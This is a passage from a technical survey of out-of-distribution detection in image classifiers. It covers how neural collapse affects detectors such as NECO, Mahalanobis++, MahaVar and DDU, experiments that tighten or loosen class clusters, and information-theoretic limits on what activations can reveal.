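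*BootOOD* (2025) criticises detectors of this type for relying on a strong separation of angles, and uses the lengths of activations instead. *CORE* (2026) found that, for normal images, the part of an activation that the final layer ignores tended to point in a direction typical of the image's class. The average cosine with that direction was higher for normal images than for foreign ones by 0.27 and 0.33 in two transformers, but by less than 0.09 in convolutional networks. A detector that treats everything in the ignored dimensions as foreign therefore discards useful information about the image's class, especially in transformers.

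### Direction and length

A detector can also use the final layer's weight vectors, as Liu and Qin (2023) do in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025. At full collapse, each training activation, measured from the overall mean μ_G, points along the weight vector w_c of its class. Their score is

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖₁

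where c is the class the network predicts, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activation's entries, and α is a small constant that they choose with the help of random pixel noise. If w_c is (2, 0), a centred activation of (3, 1) gets 1.90 from the first term and (3, 3) gets 1.41. The second term raises the score of long activations, on the hypothesis that foreign images produce shorter ones.

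The second term's contribution depends on the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.905 with or without it. For a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet, where Liu and Qin found weaker clustering, the term raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.886. Softmax confidence reached 0.898 on the CIFAR-10 test and 0.816 on the ImageNet test.

Liu and Qin's detector performed consistently well across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its AUROC averaged 0.895 over the two datasets, compared with 0.882 for the best of the other detectors, and it is about as fast as softmax confidence. Other detectors did better on each dataset individually. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.922 on CIFAR-10, and Scale, a method that enlarges activations before computing confidence, reached 0.903 on ImageNet.

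Liu and Qin also retested NECO. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC over six out-of-distribution datasets was 0.900, barely above that of softmax confidence, and it did worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 images (0.855 against 0.872). It had a clearer advantage on ImageNet (0.859 against 0.816). A gain on one trained ResNet may therefore disappear on another with the same architecture and training set.

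### Rescaling before measuring distance

Activation length is a less reliable sign of a foreign image than Liu and Qin's hypothesis suggests. Müller and Hein found that foreign images do not always produce shorter activations, and that plain Mahalanobis distance can miss those that do. In one transformer, this distance tended to increase with activation length for both normal and foreign images, so the detector classified foreign images with short activations as normal.

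They trace the problem to the covariance matrix that all classes share. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in another, with equally many images in each. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the shared standard deviation is about 2.24. An activation 4 units from the mean of the tighter class is 4 standard deviations away by that class's own spread but only 1.8 by the shared one, so it looks ordinary.

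Mahalanobis++ addresses this by first rescaling every activation to length one. In the transformer above, the rescaling halved a measure of how much the spread differed between classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the share of foreign images accepted from NINCO, a collection cleaned of ImageNet objects, fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five out-of-distribution datasets, Mahalanobis distance on rescaled activations had an average FPR95 of 34.9%, compared with 42.5% for plain Mahalanobis distance, 46.0% for NECO and 52.7% for softmax confidence. Rescaling helped all but three of the 44 classifiers. Two of the exceptions were transformers whose activation lengths were already regular, which fits the explanation that rescaling helps by making those lengths more regular. On CIFAR-100, rescaling lowered the average FPR95 over eight classifiers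 from 52.5% to 44.1%.

Rescaling also fixed some failures on simple images. Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a failure whenever a detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. In three networks, plain Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none. They point out that images with little variation often produce short activations. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) instead attributes detectors' failure to flag simple geometric patterns to collapse, arguing that it squeezes most of the variation in the activations into a few directions.

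### Distances to all the classes

Mahalanobis++ uses only the distance to the nearest class. MahaVar, which Kim and Yoon introduced in May 2026, adds the variance of the distances to all classes:

S(x) = −min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

Here d_c is the rescaled squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, and α sets the weight of the new term. The variance tends to be higher for normal images, which are close to only one class. For example, squared distances of 1, 9 and 9 have a variance of 14.2, while squared distances of 5, 6 and 7 have a variance of 0.67.

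In the ideal geometry, this variance turns out to be NECO in another form. Let the class means form a simplex, each with length R and measured from their common centre, and let φ be a new activation rescaled to length one. Then

‖φ − μ_c‖² = 1 + R² − 2 φ·μ_c

Only the last term varies between classes, and it averages zero because the class means sum to zero. The variance is therefore four times the average of (φ·μ_c)², which for a simplex of C classes equals

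Var_c = 4R² ‖Pφ‖² / (C − 1)

where P projects onto the space that the class means span. Since φ has length one, ‖Pφ‖ is its NECO score. With three classes in the plane of the first two axes and R = 1, the variance is twice the square of that score: 1.98 for (3, 4, 0.5) and 0.67 for (1, 1, 2).

The formula also helps explain why the variance alone is a poor detector, with an AUROC of only 0.599 on ImageNet. An activation that points halfway between two class means has the same variance as one that points straight at a class mean, because both lie entirely in the plane.

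Kim and Yoon prove that normal images have the higher variance when a foreign activation is at a wide enough angle to every class mean, but they also show that the nearest distance already ranks the two correctly in this case. The variance can correct the ranking only when a foreign image lands closer to a class mean than a normal image does and the normal image has a larger share of its activation in the class subspace. The average share was larger for normal images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many dimensions as classes, but as with NECO, the averages don't show how individual images compare.

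### How large the margins are

The table gives the AUROC of six detectors in Kim and Yoon's tests, averaged over six out-of-distribution datasets for each CIFAR dataset and five for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (mean of three networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 0.787 | 0.808 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
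| Liu and Qin's detector | 0.904 | 0.814 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
| MahaVar | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |

Most of the improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance comes from rescaling. The variance term adds about 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and 0.003 on CIFAR-10. It also helps more when the last layer has enough dimensions for a simplex. On ImageNet it added about 0.012 for the two networks with more dimensions than classes, but only 0.003 for ViT-B, which has too few.

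The variance term can improve the average AUROC while making detection much worse on one test set. When the CIFAR-10 network received photographs of house numbers, the term lowered the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.852, which is worse than softmax confidence. Kim and Yoon also choose α using foreign images, which a developer would not have for an unforeseen failure. For ImageNet, these images come from the same collection as one of the five test sets, and for CIFAR, from the same collection as one of the six.

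How researchers implement a baseline can change its score by much more than these gains. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the same six foreign collections, plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.694 in Liu and Qin's table and 0.881 in Kim and Yoon's, possibly because Kim and Yoon add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it. Without such a constant, directions with almost no spread can dominate the distance, and collapse creates many of them. The same new detector can therefore appear to be a large improvement over one implementation of the baseline but not the other.

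FPR95 is even harder to compare between these papers. Softmax confidence has nearly the same AUROC in both tables, but its FPR95 is 37.2% in Liu and Qin's and 51.3% in Kim and Yoon's. Liu and Qin took most of their baseline figures from OpenOOD, which sets the detection threshold so that 95% of anomalies are caught, while Kim and Yoon set it so that 95% of normal images are accepted.

### Which detector wins where

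Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores in a study that first appeared in November 2025. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using four training sets with 10, 20, 100 and 200 classes. They sorted foreign image collections into near, middle and far by their distances in CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions. They ranked detectors by how many errors a system would make as it accepted more inputs in order of their scores, counting each accepted foreign image as an error. They reported groups of leading detectors that they could not tell apart statistically.

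For VGG-13, scores that use the logits did best on near collections, particularly the largest logit and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. Geometric scores were more competitive on middle and far collections. Among the geometric scores, CTM and fDBD did best. CTM compares the direction of an activation with that of a typical activation for the class, and fDBD measures how far an activation lies from the boundaries between classes.

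Different scores did best on the transformer. No family of scores led on near collections. On middle collections, the best score for three of the four training sets fits a curved surface to normal activations and measures how badly that surface reproduces a new one. On far collections, the best scores included some that measure the part of an activation outside the main subspace. The transformer was much less collapsed than VGG-13. Its class means and weight vectors differed by 0.85 to 1.27 on a scale where full collapse is 0, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13. The detectors based most closely on the theory of collapse therefore did best in the most collapsed network.

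The effect of the number of classes is less clear, because the images also differ between datasets. For VGG-13, CTM worked well on the 200-class dataset, where collapse was strong, and fDBD worked well on CIFAR-100, where class means and weights were less well aligned. Mahalanobis++ usually beat plain Mahalanobis distance on the smaller datasets but was rarely among the top detectors. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it was the best detector in 34% of tests, more often than any other.

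Architecture can matter more than any of this. In Kim and Yoon's ImageNet tests, Scale had the best AUROC on a ResNet (0.904) but scored only 0.636 and 0.686 on two transformers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried removing the directions in which training activations vary least before scoring. On convolutional networks, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. The directions in which neural collapse removes variation therefore seem to add more noise than signal, although in theory they should help a distance score most.

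### Choosing a detector from the collapse metrics

If the best detector depends on the geometry, a developer might choose one by measuring the geometry, without any foreign images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier described each trained network by eight measures of collapse, then tested whether the detectors ranked similarly on networks with similar measures. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the architecture and training method. It was still between 0.32 and 0.59 when they controlled for how well the networks classified normal images.

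They then trained a simple predictor on the VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNets. The predictor used only the eight measures to shortlist about eight of the 22 detectors for each network. They scored each shortlist by its regret, the gap between its best detector and the best of all 22. Compared with always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice, the shortlists reduced average regret by 55% on near collections, 75% on middle ones and 80% on far ones.

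These figures overstate the practical benefit, because regret is calculated for the best detector on the shortlist, which is known only after seeing the results. Picking the best detector from a random shortlist of the same size gives more than half of the improvement. On near collections, for example, regret was 2.08 for CTM, 1.46 for a random shortlist and 0.93 for the predicted one. The collapse measures are still useful, since the predicted shortlists had 36% to 65% less regret than random ones, but the developer has to choose among eight detectors without knowing which is best.

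The method also did not work on less similar networks. For fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet classifiers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones.

These results do not show that collapse causes a detector to succeed, because the researchers compared networks that happened to differ in collapse and left deliberate changes to collapse for future work. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also reports that forcing classes into tighter clusters harmed detection, which conflicts with a simple rule that more collapse is better.

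### Foreign images and bad reasons

All of these benchmarks test whether a classifier with a fixed list of classes can recognise images from outside that list. This ability is useful in itself, for instance in a camera system that must not label an unknown animal as a known one. It is much easier to score than mechanistic anomaly detection, because the dataset an image comes from determines whether the detector should flag it. Li and colleagues argue that such scores measure the wrong thing even for this task.

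The benchmark design leaves out inputs that are new but harmless. For an image of a foreign class, none of the classifier's labels is correct, so every alarm counts as a success. A language model, by contrast, can handle many new kinds of input well. The monitor that flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations would have scored almost perfectly on them under the rules of an image benchmark.

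The design also gives no credit for flagging an ordinary input that the network classifies for a bad reason. Suppose a classifier normally recognises trucks by their shape but labels one test photograph "truck" because of a watermark in the corner. The photograph belongs to a familiar class and the label is correct, so the benchmark counts it as normal. Flagging it because of the unusual reliance on the watermark would therefore count as a false alarm.

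## Experiments that strengthen or weaken collapse

Networks that differ in collapse usually differ in other ways too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 image classifiers trained in different ways. Even with the same architecture, classification accuracy did not reliably predict how well 21 detectors worked. To learn whether collapse itself helps a detector, researchers have to change the degree of collapse and hold the rest of the training fixed. Several groups have tried this, and their results seem to conflict.

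### Keeping distances intact

An older line of work tried to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives foreign inputs the same activations as familiar ones. In 2020 van Amersfoort and colleagues suggested that this is a major reason why detectors fail. Their remedy was to keep the network sensitive to distance, so that for any two inputs x and x′

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

with a and b both above zero. The lower bound stops the network from merging different images, and the upper bound stops a small change to an image from moving its activation far.

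Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, pursues this goal with small changes to a ResNet. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction g(x) to its input x, and DDU limits how much each layer can stretch distances, a technique called spectral normalisation. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1, then

‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − c)‖x − x′‖

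This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.9, one block preserves at least a tenth of the distance, but eight blocks in a row are guaranteed to preserve only a hundred-millionth of it. DDU also replaces the ReLU with a "leaky" version that lets a fraction of each negative value through, and changes how the network shrinks the image between stages. After training, it fits a Gaussian to each class's activations and flags inputs that have low density.

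Faster neural collapse improved DDU in the first experiment to test its effect. This may seem surprising, because exact collapse would give two different training pictures of cats the same activation, which would violate the lower bound.

### Normalising activations during training

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added one line of code to DDU to divide each activation vector by its length before it enters the final layer. They trained 15 ResNet-18 networks per condition on CIFAR-10. After 60 passes through the data, the average spread within classes relative to the spread between them was 0.17 with normalisation and 2.69 without. The table gives the mean AUROC for three collections of images from outside CIFAR-10. Short training means 60 passes for ResNet-18 and 100 for ResNet-50.

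| Network and foreign images | Normalised, short training | Not normalised, short training | Not normalised, 350 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.824 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.894 |
| ResNet-50, house numbers | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.955 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.837 | 0.871 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.894 |

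Normalisation also made the results more consistent. On house numbers, the worst of the 15 ResNet-18 networks trained with normalisation had an AUROC of 0.924, while the worst trained for 350 passes without it had 0.877. DDU's own changes had much less effect in this test. After 60 passes without normalisation, the mean AUROC on house numbers was 0.912 with them and 0.910 without them.

These gains do not show that collapse was the cause. Normalisation changes both how the network trains and the vectors that the detector scores, and Müller and Hein improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by rescaling activations after training, without changing the network. The correlation between collapse and detection during training does not establish the cause either. In the unnormalised networks, the correlation between unequal class angles and AUROC was −0.89 over 350 passes, so detection improved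 as the angles evened out. But both improve as a network learns, and the correlation disappeared between passes 150 and 350.

The same researchers later changed their explanation. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, point out that collapse pushes all activations towards the same length, which erases any information the length might carry about familiarity. If the network normalises activations during training, the loss depends only on their direction. Its gradient g is then perpendicular to the activation z, and a training step of size η changes the squared length to

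‖z − ηg‖² = ‖z‖² + η²‖g‖²

Every update therefore makes the activation slightly longer. Haas and colleagues argue that updates favour features shared by many images, so greater length before normalisation becomes a sign that the input is familiar. A ResNet-18 trained this way separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.974 using length alone. They now write that "neural collapse is not necessary for our method to work".

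This history helps explain why later papers cite the 2022 experiment for opposite conclusions. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapsed models detect foreign inputs better. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that representations close to collapse harm detection and that normalisation partly repairs the damage. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the measurements, since normalisation made the networks far more collapsed. It does have some support from another part of the 2022 paper, where the researchers trained networks directly for collapse.

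### Training for tighter classes

For that experiment, Haas and colleagues took the 15 unnormalised ResNet-18 networks after 50 passes and continued training each one in two ways. The control group kept the usual cross-entropy loss. The other group trained only on the sum of the collapse measures, to reduce the spread within classes and make the angles between them more equal. After two passes, AUROC on house numbers had risen by 0.038 in the collapse group and 0.008 in the control group. The control group's average gain never exceeded 0.017 in 20 passes. But after about five passes, nearly all the networks in the collapse group had begun to get worse.

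In a later version of the paper, Haas and colleagues examined this decline by ranking 10,000 normal test images together with the foreign ones and counting the foreign images among the 10,000 that looked most normal. Training on the collapse measures first lowered this count, then raised it by more than 500 within 20 passes. Cross-entropy raised it much less, by an average of 54 when a normalised network was trained for an extra 90 passes and by at most 20 when an unnormalised one was trained from 350 to 500 passes. They conclude that too much direct pressure to collapse pulls foreign images into the class clusters along with normal ones, but they infer this from the count rising while the classes tightened and did not measure where the foreign images went.

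The two kinds of training reached similar values on the collapse measures despite the large difference in errors, so those measures miss something that matters for detection. The experiment does not show what that is, because training for the collapse group also dropped the cross-entropy loss, which normally trains a network to tell classes apart.

CenterLoss tightens classes by adding a penalty to cross-entropy for the distance between each activation and its class centre. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Rahul Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. With the penalty, the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5, but average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937, with a drop on all three foreign collections. Ray suggests that very tight clusters make the covariance matrix unreliable or leave too little room between classes.

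This is weak evidence of harm. The comparison uses only one random seed, and the difference between the two versions, 0.012, is half the range across five networks trained with the penalty from different seeds (0.921 to 0.945). Ray's detector also learned to combine three scores using 5,000 house-number photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how the penalty affects a detector that has never seen a foreign image.

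### Collapse in one layer but not another

Harun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both strong and weak collapse by putting them in different layers. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and added a two-layer section, the projector, between the feature extractor and the final layer. In the feature extractor, they weakened collapse with a term that pushes each activation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

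−(1/N) Σ_n log( min over i ≠ n of ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖ )

Here z̄ is an activation rescaled to length one. If two images have the same rescaled activation, the distance is zero and the penalty is infinite. They encouraged collapse in the projector by freezing its weights in a simplex arrangement and normalising its output.

They tested detection with the energy score on eight collections of foreign images. In VGG-17, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, a detector using the projector's activations accepted 65% of foreign images, while one using the less collapsed feature extractor accepted 88%. But a small classifier trained on the projector's activations misclassified 66% of images from new classes, compared with 42% for the feature extractor. ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer showed the same trade-off between detecting foreign images and learning new classes. This agrees with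 the earlier finding that networks that had collapsed onto broad groups were worse starting points for learning finer classes.

Compared with ordinary networks, the full method reduced the share of foreign images accepted from 95% to 65% for VGG-17, from 97% to 70% for ResNet-18 and from 90% to 83% for the transformer. These gains are large, but the baseline is very weak, since a detector that assigned scores at random would accept 95%. The transformer result also doesn't fit the idea that more collapse improves detection, because its projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network's last layer but still gave better detection.

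Five versions of VGG-17 with different projectors allow a closer check on whether tighter classes were responsible.

| Projector | Spread within classes | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, two layers | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Frozen, two layers, no normalisation | 0.579 | 68.9% |
| Frozen, two layers, wider | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Trainable, two layers | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Frozen, one layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |

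Harun and colleagues emphasise that freezing the projector and normalising its output each tightened the classes and improved detection. But none of their four measures of collapse ranks the five versions in the same order as detection does. For example, the one-layer projector had tighter classes than the version with the best detection, but its detection was far worse.

The frozen weights also do less than their name suggests. In the standard form that the paper gives, a frozen layer multiplies its input by

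√(D/(D − 1)) · (I − (1/D)11ᵀ)

where D is the layer's width, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. This operation subtracts the average entry from every entry and rescales the result very slightly. It removes one direction out of D and so cannot squeeze a class together by itself. The tightening must come from how the rest of the network trains around the frozen layers, or from a nonlinear step between them. A comparison with frozen layers of some other form would show whether the simplex mattered, but the controls in the paper only compare frozen layers with trainable ones.

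### Narrow training data

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet cover many kinds of scene and object, but practical classifiers are often trained on only one kind of image. In a collection of microscope slides, every class shares the same staining, magnification and texture. These shared properties don't distinguish the classes, so training does little to preserve features that respond to them. Yang and colleagues argue, with a supporting proof, that a network trained on such images becomes insensitive to the differences between a slide and a satellite photograph.

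They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight narrow image collections, including tissue samples, satellite images, food and yoga poses. They measured how compressed the activations were by their effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. If all the variance is split equally among five directions, the effective rank is 5. In six of the collections, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the activations had 2,048 dimensions. In the other two, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, which vary a lot within each class, it was about 62 and 13 times the number of classes.

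The intervention uses a teacher, DINOv2, a model already trained on varied images. For each training image, the researchers take the teacher's activation and remove the part that lies along the differences between class means. The network learns to predict the direction of the remainder while it learns to classify. The teacher is needed only during training. Effective rank rose in 39 of 40 combinations of collection and data split, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 for satellite images and from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga poses.

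The intervention also improved detection. With the threshold set to catch 95% of images from other domains, Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 25.6% of normal images before the intervention and 13.9% after it. For unfamiliar classes within the same domain, such as a new type of tissue, this false alarm rate fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, which is still far too high for most uses. With the teacher's own activations, the rate was 1.1% for other domains but 81.2% for unfamiliar classes. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. Mahalanobis distance did worse on these networks than on ordinary ones, with false alarm rates of 32.0% for other domains and 80.8% for unfamiliar classes.

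The teacher weakens collapse, but it also supplies knowledge from a much larger and more varied set of images, and that knowledge could improve detection without any change in compression. When the network being trained was a DINOv2 model, which already had the knowledge, the figure for other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Training with a term that spreads out activations without a teacher, like the one in Harun and colleagues' feature extractor, would separate the two effects.

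### Recovering differences that collapse has compressed

A detector may still be able to use a difference that training has made very small. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Ningkang Peng and colleagues leave the network unchanged and alter the detector's score. They split each activation into a principal part, which contains most of the variance, and a residual part. They compute a nearest-neighbour distance in each part, divide it by its standard deviation on normal images, and combine the results. A residual distance of 0.1 is negligible next to a principal distance of 10, but if residual distances on normal images have a standard deviation of 0.01, the scaled residual distance is also 10.

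On a network trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the FPR95 for handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%. Peng and colleagues also report that the energy score, which uses only the logits, had an FPR95 of 0.01% on the same digits, so the network's output still separated them almost perfectly. This considerably narrows their claim that collapse blinds detectors to simple patterns, because only certain distance scores missed the digits. The new score helped much less on ImageNet, where the average FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 54.6% and the FPR95 for two of the seven out-of-distribution datasets rose.

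In their theoretical argument, collapse is an advantage. If the average scores of normal and foreign images differ by at least Δ, and normal scores have standard deviation σ, then a threshold halfway across the gap gives a false alarm rate of at most 4σ²/Δ². With Δ = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 4% to 0.04%. But the argument assumes that Δ stays the same as σ shrinks, and the experiments on tighter classes cast doubt on this. Measurements by Yang and colleagues partly support the assumption. Even in their ordinary, heavily compressed networks, foreign images on average had more of their activation outside the class subspace than normal images did in 38 of 40 data splits.

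Other methods add a new training signal. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports feature collapse in networks trained with normalised logits, and better detection after adding a loss term that depends on distances between activations. BootOOD trains an extra head on synthetic outliers. If that head detects more foreign images, the improvement may come from the outliers instead of the geometry, so BootOOD is a poor test of whether collapse helps.

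### Why the results seem to conflict

A distance score depends on how far new normal images lie from their class mean and how far foreign images lie from it. Stronger collapse can shrink both distances. For example, if the first falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second from 3 to 2.5, their ratio rises from 3 to 5 and detection improves. If more training then reduces them to 0.4 and 1.2, the ratio drops back to 3. The usual measures of collapse describe only the training images, so they would show collapse increasing steadily throughout. This would account for the rise and fall in Haas and colleagues' experiment, and for networks with similar collapse but very different error counts. It leaves open why the foreign distance stays large in some experiments and not in others.

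Whether collapse is forced or emerges by itself doesn't determine how it affects detection. Forcing it harmed detection far more than ordinary training did in Haas and colleagues' networks, but the frozen projector improved detection in Harun and colleagues'. Unforced collapse can also accompany worse detection. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on narrow collections with ordinary cross-entropy, its effective rank declined while false alarms tended to rise.

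The type of foreign image affects the size of the results more than their direction. The teacher lowered false alarms by about 11 percentage points for both other domains and unfamiliar classes, and CenterLoss reduced AUROC on all three of Ray's test sets. Compared with 350 passes of ordinary training, normalisation helped ResNet-18 most on house numbers. However, it made ResNet-50 worse on house numbers and on no other images.

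The choice of layer has better support. In Harun and colleagues' VGG-17, the term that weakened collapse in the feature extractor lowered the share of foreign images accepted at the projector from 67.5% to 65.1%. Late collapse may do less harm if earlier layers have kept the differences between images. But the drop is small, and in Haas and colleagues' experiment, detection at a single layer first improved and then got worse.

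The variety of the training data is the explanation that best fits the strongest results. Stronger collapse went with better detection, at least up to a point, in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classes, but with worse detection in networks trained on narrow collections. A plausible reason is that a network needs many different features to tell trucks from frogs and ships from cats, and a foreign image is likely to disturb some of them. A network that only has to distinguish types of tissue needs fewer features. This explanation is tentative because none of these studies applied the same intervention to both varied and narrow data. It also doesn't account for the late decline on CIFAR-10, which would need a separate explanation, such as excessive compression.

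A factorial experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would build a varied and a narrow training set with the same number of classes and images, and train the same architecture on both. They would start from a common checkpoint and bring the last layer to the same level of collapse in two ways, by training longer with cross-entropy and by adding a collapse penalty to cross-entropy. They would run each version with and without a term that spreads out activations in earlier layers, using many random seeds. They would score near, far and very simple foreign images with the same detectors, and record how far normal and foreign images lie from the class means.

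If variety matters most, extra collapse should help on the varied set and hurt on the narrow one, however researchers produce it. If forcing collapse is the problem, the penalty should hurt on both sets, but longer training should not. If the layer matters most, whether extra collapse helps should depend on the term in the earlier layers. If the type of foreign image matters most, extra collapse in a single network should help on some test sets and hurt on others.

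## Theory: what activations cannot reveal

When a detector misses an anomaly, either its score is poor or the activations contain nothing that a better score could use. If its assumptions hold, a proof about every possible score can distinguish these cases, which is hard to do by testing particular scores.

The simplest limit concerns information. A score computed from activations has the form s(h(x)), so two inputs with the same activation get the same score, whatever function s is. The same reasoning applies to groups of inputs. Let P be the distribution of activations for normal inputs and Q the distribution for anomalies. For any score and any threshold,

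false positive rate + share of anomalies missed ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of activations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If TV is 0.3, a detector that flags 1% of normal inputs misses at least 69% of anomalies, however much reference data it has.

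### Domain feature collapse

In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), Yang and colleagues argue that training on a single kind of image erases the information a detector needs. They split an image x into two independent parts. The class features x_y determine the label y, and the domain features x_d indicate what kind of image it is, such as a satellite photograph or a tissue slide. They then assume that training chooses a representation z that keeps everything x reveals about the label and minimises

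I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β is a constant. The first term penalises information about the image and the second rewards information about the label. This is an idealised account of training called the information bottleneck, not a loss that developers normally use. The theorem is that every such z has I(x_d; z) = 0.

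The proof compares the sizes of representations. All representations that keep the label information have the same second term, so the smallest among them has the lowest loss. With four equally common classes, the label takes two bits. Also recording one independent yes-or-no domain property would bring the total to three bits and raise the loss.

Real training need not compress this far, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. I think there is also a gap between the theorem and its application. The theorem measures information over the training images only, and zero information there does not imply that foreign images will look normal. Suppose some domain property t lies between 0 and 1 in every training image, and one unit computes relu(t − 2). The unit outputs 0 on every training image, so it carries no information about t there. For a foreign image with t = 5 it outputs 3, which a distance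 score could easily flag.

For networks that compress only partly, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which converts information into a minimum error rate. Let d record whether an image comes from the training domain or from elsewhere, with both equally likely. Any detector that reads only z then has an error rate e that satisfies

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z), where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

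If the activations carry 0.1 bits about d, every detector is wrong on at least 32% of images. If they carry 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 narrow image collections. Their abstract gives an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits, but their detailed results show 38.2% for softmax confidence in a network trained on slides of colon tissue. The 53.0% figure is the average FPR95 for softmax confidence over eight outside collections, with values ranging from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures.

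Neither figure shows that the activations had lost the information. On the same network, a nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 26.7% on the digits and 13.2% on average, so much of the failure came from the softmax score. Fano's inequality also gives a lower bound on the information in the activations from a detector's error rate. A detector with error rates of 5% on one group and 26.7% on the other is wrong on about 16% of an equal mix, which is possible only if the activations carry at least 0.37 bits about d, whereas total collapse would leave none. Yang and colleagues say that they did not measure zero information, and that a detector can do badly because it uses the available information inefficiently.

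### Earlier layers and pretrained features

A detector can avoid the limit in the information argument by reading earlier layers. Each layer can lose information about the input but cannot add any, so a detector that reads every layer, including the input, has all of it. But an early layer of a tissue classifier also records brightness, orientation and many other properties that vary harmlessly, and the detector has no examples to show which properties matter.

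Yang and colleagues propose filtering images by domain with a second network, the pretrained DINOv2 model. The filter passes each image through DINOv2, measures the distance to the 50th nearest training image, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images satisfy. An ordinary detector then scores the remaining images using the classifier's own activations. Across ten of the 11 collections, adding the filter to a nearest-neighbour score reduced the average FPR95 for other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. The FPR95 for unfamiliar classes within the domain stayed at about 64%.

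The eleventh collection, photographs of rocks, shows how sensitive the threshold is to outliers. Its training images included outliers such as a marble countertop, and these loosened the threshold so much that the FPR95 was still 52.5% with the filter. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training images instead of 99% reduced the FPR95 to 27.9%.

The DINOv2 filter works well for recognising foreign images, but it is much less useful for mechanistic anomaly detection because DINOv2 does not capture how the classifier reaches its answers. If the classifier processes an ordinary image in an unusual way, the filter will not flag it.

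### The best measure depends on the anomaly

In their July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues argue that common detectors test whether activations are unusual or predictions are uncertain, when they should test whether an input came from a different distribution. They describe two problems this causes for detectors that read activations. The first is that foreign and normal inputs can have indistinguishable activations, as with the dogs and cats.

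To estimate how often this happens in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of both normal and foreign images, using labels that no real detector would have. They call its remaining error irreducible. This error fell only slowly as models grew. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, it was still above 5% when the task was to separate ImageNet from similar photographs of other classes.

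"Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. In the earlier example, the product of three activations is always +1 on trusted inputs. A linear classifier would barely beat guessing at recognising inputs with a product of −1, although the product separates them perfectly from trusted inputs. The test also covers only one layer.

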